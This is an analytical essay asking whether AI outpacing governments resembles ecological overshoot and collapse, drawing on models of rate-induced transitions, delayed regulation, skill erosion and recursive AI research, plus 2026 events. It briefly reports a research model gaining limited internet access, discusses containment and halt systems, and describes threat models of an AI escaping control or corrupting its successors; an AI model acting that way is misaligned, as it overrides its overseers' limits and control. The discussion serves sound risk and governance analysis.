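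A related post, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, sets the limit for 2022 at 10^24 calculations per training run. OpenAI used an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so the cap would have delayed that model from 2023 to 2029. The post credits the 0.2 figure to Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, and notes that it matches the growth rate of training compute before the deep-learning boom of the 2010s, but the figure isn't based on any measurement of how fast economies adapt.

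Commenters on Nardo's post objected that firms can skip generations of models, just as some developing countries went straight to mobile phones without installing landlines. If so, the adjustment periods overlap, and a new model need not add another 5 to 10 years of adjustment. One commenter guessed that ChatGPT would move about 10 percent of labour to different work and GPT-4 another 4 percent, and argued that it is better to spread such shifts over years than over three months.

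But if firms take years to reorganise, as step 2 assumes, they will also take years to lay people off, and the sudden unemployment in step 3 won't happen. The argument is stronger for harms that don't depend on employers, such as fraud, because a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. Even then, the argument includes a limit and a delay, but no erosion of the limit. Nardo expects the economy to settle into a new and richer balance if AI slows down, and doesn't claim that going too fast would permanently reduce how much change the economy can absorb.

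### Rate-induced transitions

Ecologists and mathematicians have a more precise account of how the speed of a change can cause damage. A coral reef can evolve to tolerate warmer water if the sea warms slowly, but may die if the same warming happens quickly. *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues, 2023) presents a general model of this effect.

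In the model, a system does best when outside conditions match those it is suited to. When conditions change, the system adapts by closing a fixed share of the mismatch per unit of time. If conditions move at a steady speed r and the system adapts at rate α, the mismatch approaches r/α. The healthy state exists only while the mismatch is below 1.

Suppose a system adapts at a rate of 0.2 a year. If conditions change by 0.1 a year, the mismatch levels off at 0.5 and the system survives. If they change by 0.3 a year, the mismatch rises toward 1.5, passing 1 after about five and a half years, and the system collapses if the change continues for long enough. The same total change at the slower speed would not cause a collapse. The size of the change still matters somewhat, because the mismatch can never exceed the total change, so a healthy, well-matched system can survive a total change of less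 than 1 at any speed.

Vasconcelos and colleagues give AI as one of their examples. They write that AI develops "many orders of magnitude" faster than governments and economies adapt, and that the resulting transition could do much more harm than good. They don't measure either speed, and they don't fit the model to AI.

In overshoot, growth stops when a limit is reached, as when reindeer run out of lichen. A rate-induced transition needs no fixed limit, and the outside change continues regardless of the damage, as when the sea keeps warming after coral dies. AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. A regulator in a small country may have no influence over AI, so it faces AI as an outside change. For the world as a whole, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes accidents, public backlash and regulation as feedback that could slow AI down, and suggests that deliberately capping the rate of progress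 might ease the pressure to adapt.

The network version of the model contains something like erosion. Each system helps its neighbours adapt, so when one fails, its neighbours adapt more slowly. Poorly connected systems fail first, and well-connected ones fail later as they lose this support. If AI had this effect, a failing school system could, for example, make it harder for employers to retrain workers.

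### A regulator that reacts late

AI policy also has to respond to people who adapt to it. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models a regulator that punishes risky behaviour using old information. Risky behaviour is advantageous, so it spreads until the expected punishment cancels the advantage. That balance is stable if the regulator's information is up to date.

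When a regulator responds after a delay, stability depends on the strength of its correction, which is the share of any deviation from the balance that it removes per year. Small deviations die out only if the strength multiplied by the delay is less than π/2, or about 1.57. At a strength of 0.5 per year, the delay must therefore be shorter than about 3.1 years.

Suppose risky behaviour has been 10 units above the balance for some time, and a regulator with that strength starts to act. If the regulator's information is one year old, risky behaviour falls to about 0.4 units below the balance and then settles at the balance. If the information is four years old, risky behaviour reaches the balance after two years, but the regulator still sees it at 10 units above and keeps pushing it down. It falls to 15 units below the balance, then swings to about 21 above. In Itkin's full model, such swings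 eventually stop growing and repeat at the same size.

Itkin also simulated 240 agents in six communities and ran each combination of agent type and delay 50 times. "Fixed" agents chose between safe and risky behaviour with fixed probabilities, whatever the regulator did. "Reactive" agents took more risks whenever the latest signal suggested that punishment was unlikely. "Learning" agents also took past punishments into account. The table gives the share of runs that Itkin classed as "runaway".

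| Delay (steps) | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

A run counts as "runaway" if the share of agents choosing the riskiest behaviour passed 40 percent at any point in its second half. These runs showed a bounded oscillation, not a collapse, and the average share over that half never exceeded 30 percent. The percentage of runs classed as runaway depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the figure for reactive agents at the longest delay falls from 96 to 64 percent.

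The simulation supports the idea that delay alone can destabilise regulation, at least when those being regulated exploit the delay. An AI company that released riskier products whenever enforcement looked weak would resemble a reactive agent. Abrupt responses made runaway runs more common. At a delay of 15 steps, their share rose from 16 percent with the most gradual response to 64 percent with the sharpest. However, nothing in the model erodes, and AI capability doesn't grow. The model shows how late regulation could alternate between laxity and crackdowns, which resembles swings around a carrying capacity more than a collapse.

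### A model for pausing AI

In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, used system dynamics to model how growth in AI might provoke its own regulation. In one reinforcing loop, better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Safety research forms a balancing loop, and it also gains from better AI. Another balancing loop is political. AI causes harm, which angers the public and leads to rules that slow AI down. Activists strengthen this loop, while companies weaken it by lobbying. Lobbying also forms a reinforcing loop, because a larger industry can pay for more of it. This loop is the closest the model comes to erosion, since growth weakens the force that should limit it.

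Each step from harm to regulation takes time and weakens the response. The team therefore thinks transparency laws may matter more than they appear to, if they help governments respond faster to incidents.

In a smaller version of the model, a limiter such as regulation overtakes growth only if the gap between capability and the limiter adds to restraint faster than it adds to capability. If the two rates are equal, capability grows linearly, and if restraint is slower, capability keeps growing exponentially.

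Suppose the gap starts at 10 units, and each year capability grows by 50 percent of the gap and the limiter by 60 percent. The gap then slowly closes, and capability gains another 50 units before it stops growing. If the limiter instead grows by 100 percent of the gap, capability gains only 10. A delay like Itkin's makes the condition stricter. If the limiter responds to the gap as it was more than two years earlier, no fixed strength of response closes the gap for good in this example, because the limiter never catches up if the response is weak and the gap swings more and more widely if it is strong.

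The team acknowledges that the full model combines many uncertain and disputed assumptions, which makes its results somewhat arbitrary. The model measures most quantities on an invented scale from 0 to 1 and represents sudden scandals as a smooth rate of incidents. The team also revised it when its results looked implausible, so plausible results are not independent evidence that it is right. Nobody has done a sensitivity analysis (varying the assumptions to see whether the results hold) for lack of time and suitable tools. The team recommends the model mainly for teaching and for finding gaps in people's reasoning, and it shouldn't be used to forecast whether regulation will arrive in time.

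### What could erode?

Writers on AI have suggested that it could erode what societies need to catch up, including trust, regulators' capacity, skills and human oversight.

Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, argues that fake media and feeds designed to hold attention make it harder for people to agree on facts. Overloaded governments then regulate AI badly, and badly regulated AI adds to the overload. A collapse would need this kind of loop. But much of the evidence Lahlou cites on trust concerns older social media, including propaganda during the 2016 US election. It doesn't show how much trust newer AI has destroyed, or whether the loss has slowed regulation.

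*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar loop in regulators' capacity. Visible crises draw money and experts away from prevention, institutions delegate more decisions to AI, and their staff lose the ability to make those decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. The simulation produces the full pattern of erosion and collapse, but it assumes the loop and uses no data from real institutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity, which is different from losing capacity they already had.

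The evidence is better for skills. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, modelled the ability to solve unfamiliar problems as a stock that people maintain by exploring and experimenting. If AI supplies answers and people explore less, the stock shrinks. The loss can stay hidden while the work is familiar, which delays the correction. In Battu's illustration, the stock collapses if AI use stays above about 58 percent of its maximum. It recovers if people stop using AI completely, unless it has already fallen below about 5 percent of its maximum. Battu didn't fit these numbers to data, and the effect reverses if AI encourages people to explore more.

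A medical study suggests that some skill loss is real. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. It covered only one task and didn't test whether the skill would return with practice.

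Human oversight depends partly on such skills, because a doctor who can no longer find a growth unaided is less able to notice when the AI misses one. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) argues from earlier research that information now arrives faster than most people can process it, which makes them tired and less vigilant, but it doesn't measure oversight. Sahoo expects people to keep their votes and formal authority while real decisions pass to AI. If that is right, counting the laws that require human approval would not reveal the loss of oversight. Researchers would have to test how often the people giving approval catch a mistake.

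## Where does the comparison with overshoot and collapse fail?

### Friction that grows with speed

AI progress may meet more resistance the faster it goes, which would leave less room for an overshoot. Anton Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that a sudden burst of progress would slow itself down through three kinds of friction.

Leicht describes three effects of sudden AI adoption. The first is strain inside AI companies. A research group that suddenly has millions of customers needs staff for reliability, marketing and legal work, and large product companies tend to innovate less. Leicht thinks this is the weakest of the three effects. The second is a shortage of computing power. The number of chips available in any year depends on decisions made years earlier, so if models suddenly become more useful, companies have to take chips away from research to serve their users. The third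 is public backlash. Leicht compares weaving, where machines arrived quickly and set off violent uprisings, with farming, where they arrived slowly enough for people to move to cities and find other work.

All three are balancing loops that get stronger as growth speeds up. If they act promptly, AI will slow down before it does much damage. A shortage of chips acts promptly, but a backlash starts only after people have lost something and found others to protest with.

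Leicht considers four possible ways around the friction, though he doubts all of them. Companies could develop AI without releasing it, but then they couldn't show investors that it is worth the money. People could adopt AI directly, without waiting for institutions, but they will want a trustworthy intermediary when health or large sums are at stake. AI could help to make more chips or run better institutions, which he thinks is possible but would probably be slow. Most importantly, AI could speed up AI research. Leicht replies that a lack of good engineers isn't holding the field back, since several second-rank companies have plenty and have made no major advances. Automated researchers would also need scarce computing power for their experiments. He concedes that anyone who finds the case for a software-driven intelligence explosion convincing may not be persuaded by his model.

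That last exception looks much more important now than when he wrote. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious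 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Leicht's point about computing power holds up against this better than one might expect. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much faster the researchers must be working for capability to improve twice as fast. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to become perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate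 their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

If that is right, ten times the labour bought only a doubling of progress. The brake is strong, but it didn't prevent the acceleration.

The evidence has large gaps. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Most of the measured tasks also have clear answers. In a separate METR test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's employees found none of these evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Judgment may therefore be the next bottleneck. Still, anyone who expects friction to prevent an overshoot now has to explain why it has not slowed Anthropic.

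### Adoption as the bottleneck

The speed of research may matter less than the speed at which people put AI to use. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion is getting law firms to use the tool.

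Each stage has its own speed limit. A product has to work reliably, which a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee. Organisations have to rearrange their work around it, which took factories several decades after electric motors arrived. Regulation and institutional caution add further delay in safety-critical fields, where Narayanan and Kapoor think use trails technical capability by decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, which leaves many chances to intervene.

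A serious objection to the overshoot comparison is that if institutions decide how fast they adopt AI, a slow institution also slows the growth of the load on itself. Hospitals that take ten years to approve a tool don't face its side effects during those years.

Figures for 2026 support only part of this. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he covers. Paid use is clearly not taking decades to spread. But growth isn't uniform. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

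Revenue also doesn't measure how much people have reorganised their work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark extrapolations with the length of research tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. Both companies know the models very well and have strong reasons to use them, yet even there the models are less useful than their benchmark results imply.

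The argument is weakest where the developer is also the user. Anthropic can use its own models for research without first persuading a hospital or a law firm to adopt them, and METR thinks this use is speeding up progress. Some risks also arise before a model is released. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet.

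### Delays inside the growth loop

Delays cause overshoot in a balancing loop but slow growth in a reinforcing one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) worked out how much protection this slowing gives when AI builds better AI.

Many models of AI improving AI assume that each improvement starts producing the next one immediately. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. After t years it equals 1/(1 − t), so it becomes infinite after one year. But developers need time to design, train and test each new system. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time. If it is fixed at one year, and each generation adds the square of current capability, the yearly values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations fits into any period and each adds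 a finite amount.

Infinite growth in finite time would require the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers, and therefore their own speed, in two years. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series ends after four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could fall so far, because some experiments and training runs need a minimum amount of time.

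Regulators still have a problem, because growth can be faster than any exponential even when the generation time is fixed. In the example above, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Capability rises 21-fold between years 1 and 3 and about 78,000-fold between years 3 and 5, so a response that always takes two years falls further behind each time.

Ord thinks a milder course is plausible, in which growth speeds up while AI takes over from human researchers, becomes a faster exponential once the generation time stops falling, and flattens out as capability approaches some ceiling. But he notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would give governments an earlier signal than the finished models do.

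### No measured carrying capacity

Without common units for the load and the capacity, nobody can say that the load has exceeded the capacity. Klein and Shulski could compare the lichen on St Matthew with the lichen on an island without reindeer, but nobody has a comparable figure for a parliament or a school system. AI capability has no natural scale either. Ord points out that chess programs improve roughly linearly on the usual ratings, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

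AI might also raise the capacity. Leicht notes that modern administration and telecommunications let states do far more than before, and he thinks AI could have an effect of similar size. A labour inspectorate that used AI to read every company's filings might catch changes it now misses. This could prevent an overshoot only if the help arrived at least as fast as the problems.

However, researchers can measure delays without knowing the limit. Liu, for example, proposes indicators for each of the three stages of governance lag in embodied AI.

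| Stage | Delay to measure | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the change | From deployment until its effects on tasks are reliably visible | How often companies report, and what share of deployments the reports cover |
| Acting on it | From a verified signal to a substantive response | Whether the response was a review, retraining or a competition case |
| Helping people | From measurable effects on wages, hours or regional jobs until support arrives | How many of the affected workers and regions get support |

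The share of deployments covered matters because a government can respond quickly to everything it sees and still miss most of what is happening. Liu also sets a useful test for when to stop measuring response time. To count as substantive, a response must change an enforceable obligation, open a formal review, activate a funded programme or deliver material support. Speeches and early consultations don't count.

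Liu proposes automatic triggers based on such data. In a warehouse business, for instance, a review might start when the robots' operating hours rise by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10 percent. Liu presents these thresholds as illustrations and has not tested them.

All of this measures governance lag. Evidence of overshoot and collapse would have to show that the load itself reduces capacity. For example, an agency with the same staff and budget might settle fewer cases each year as AI-related complaints rise. Until someone finds such a fall, calling governance lag "overshoot" only makes it sound more alarming.

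### Loss of control without a visible overshoot

A society in overshoot should notice symptoms such as growing backlogs, worse services and falling trust. A powerful AI system could escape human control before any of these appeared. Ord describes two ways self-improving AI could remove the warning. Capability might jump so far from one release to the next that society never sees the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Or a single AI with aims its developers didn't intend could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Neither requires institutions to erode first, so court queues and opinion polls would be the wrong things to monitor.

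The reindeer case offers a partial reply. Their numbers also showed no sign of the coming crash, but Klein thought the loss of lichen had left them vulnerable to a bad winter. Eroded institutions could similarly make a sudden accident more likely, or harder to contain, if few people could still check an AI's work. Erosion would then be a contributing cause at most, and people couldn't use it to predict when control was about to fail.

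Better warning signs would come from inside the companies, such as containment failures and the share of research done by AI. But these can also reach the public late. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models rather than what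 it had observed. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, the public learned of it almost four months late.

METR warned in May that Anthropic's previous risk report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research. In line with the objection, the company was watching for the wrong event, full automation, and could have missed an acceleration that came first.

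### How fast governments and companies have responded

Whether four months is a long time depends on how fast AI improves. METR usually measures this by the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes human experts. In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, which the table uses. It also reports that METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

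| Interval | Length | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause of some training, announced in August 2026 | 2 weeks | 8% |
| OpenAI's pause of training and evaluation, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | 11 days | 6% |
| US withdrawal of two Anthropic models, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | 19 days | 11% |
| Anthropic's threshold, from the possible crossing to the announcement | 118 days | 96% |
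| EU delay of its rules for many high-risk systems, August 2026 to December 2027 | 16 months | 16-fold |
| EU AI Act, from publication in July 2024 until those rules apply | Almost 41 months | Over 1,000-fold |

The first three rows show how long a measure lasted, not how long it took to put in place. The last two assume the trend continues until the end of 2027. With a doubling time of seven months, growth would be about fivefold during the EU's 16-month delay. Naam's figures suggest that ability at real work is also growing more slowly than the benchmarks imply. But under either doubling time, the companies and the US government acted within a fraction of one doubling time once they had decided to, while the EU's timetable spans several.

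A fast reaction can still be ineffective. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which meets Liu's test because it changed an enforceable obligation. The models were back within three weeks. The June executive order had called for a voluntary framework, with government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration would not release information about the framework, so outsiders can't judge whether it catches dangerous models. A check before release also comes too late for risks that arise while a company uses a model internally.

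OpenAI dealt more directly with the cause of its problem. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models keep testing the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. However, noticing the problem before giving that order may take far longer. The changes also bind only OpenAI, so a competitor could continue without them.

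The EU has the opposite combination. Its rules will bind every company that sells high-risk AI in Europe, but they arrive late, and lawmakers delayed them further in July 2026. The rules for uses such as hiring and education moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products that already need safety checks moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The rules go out of date more slowly than the thousandfold growth in the table might suggest, because they depend mainly on what people use a system for. A requirement that someone oversee an AI that screens job applicants still makes sense when the AI gets better. The rules are much less suited to a danger that arises inside a laboratory before the system goes on sale.
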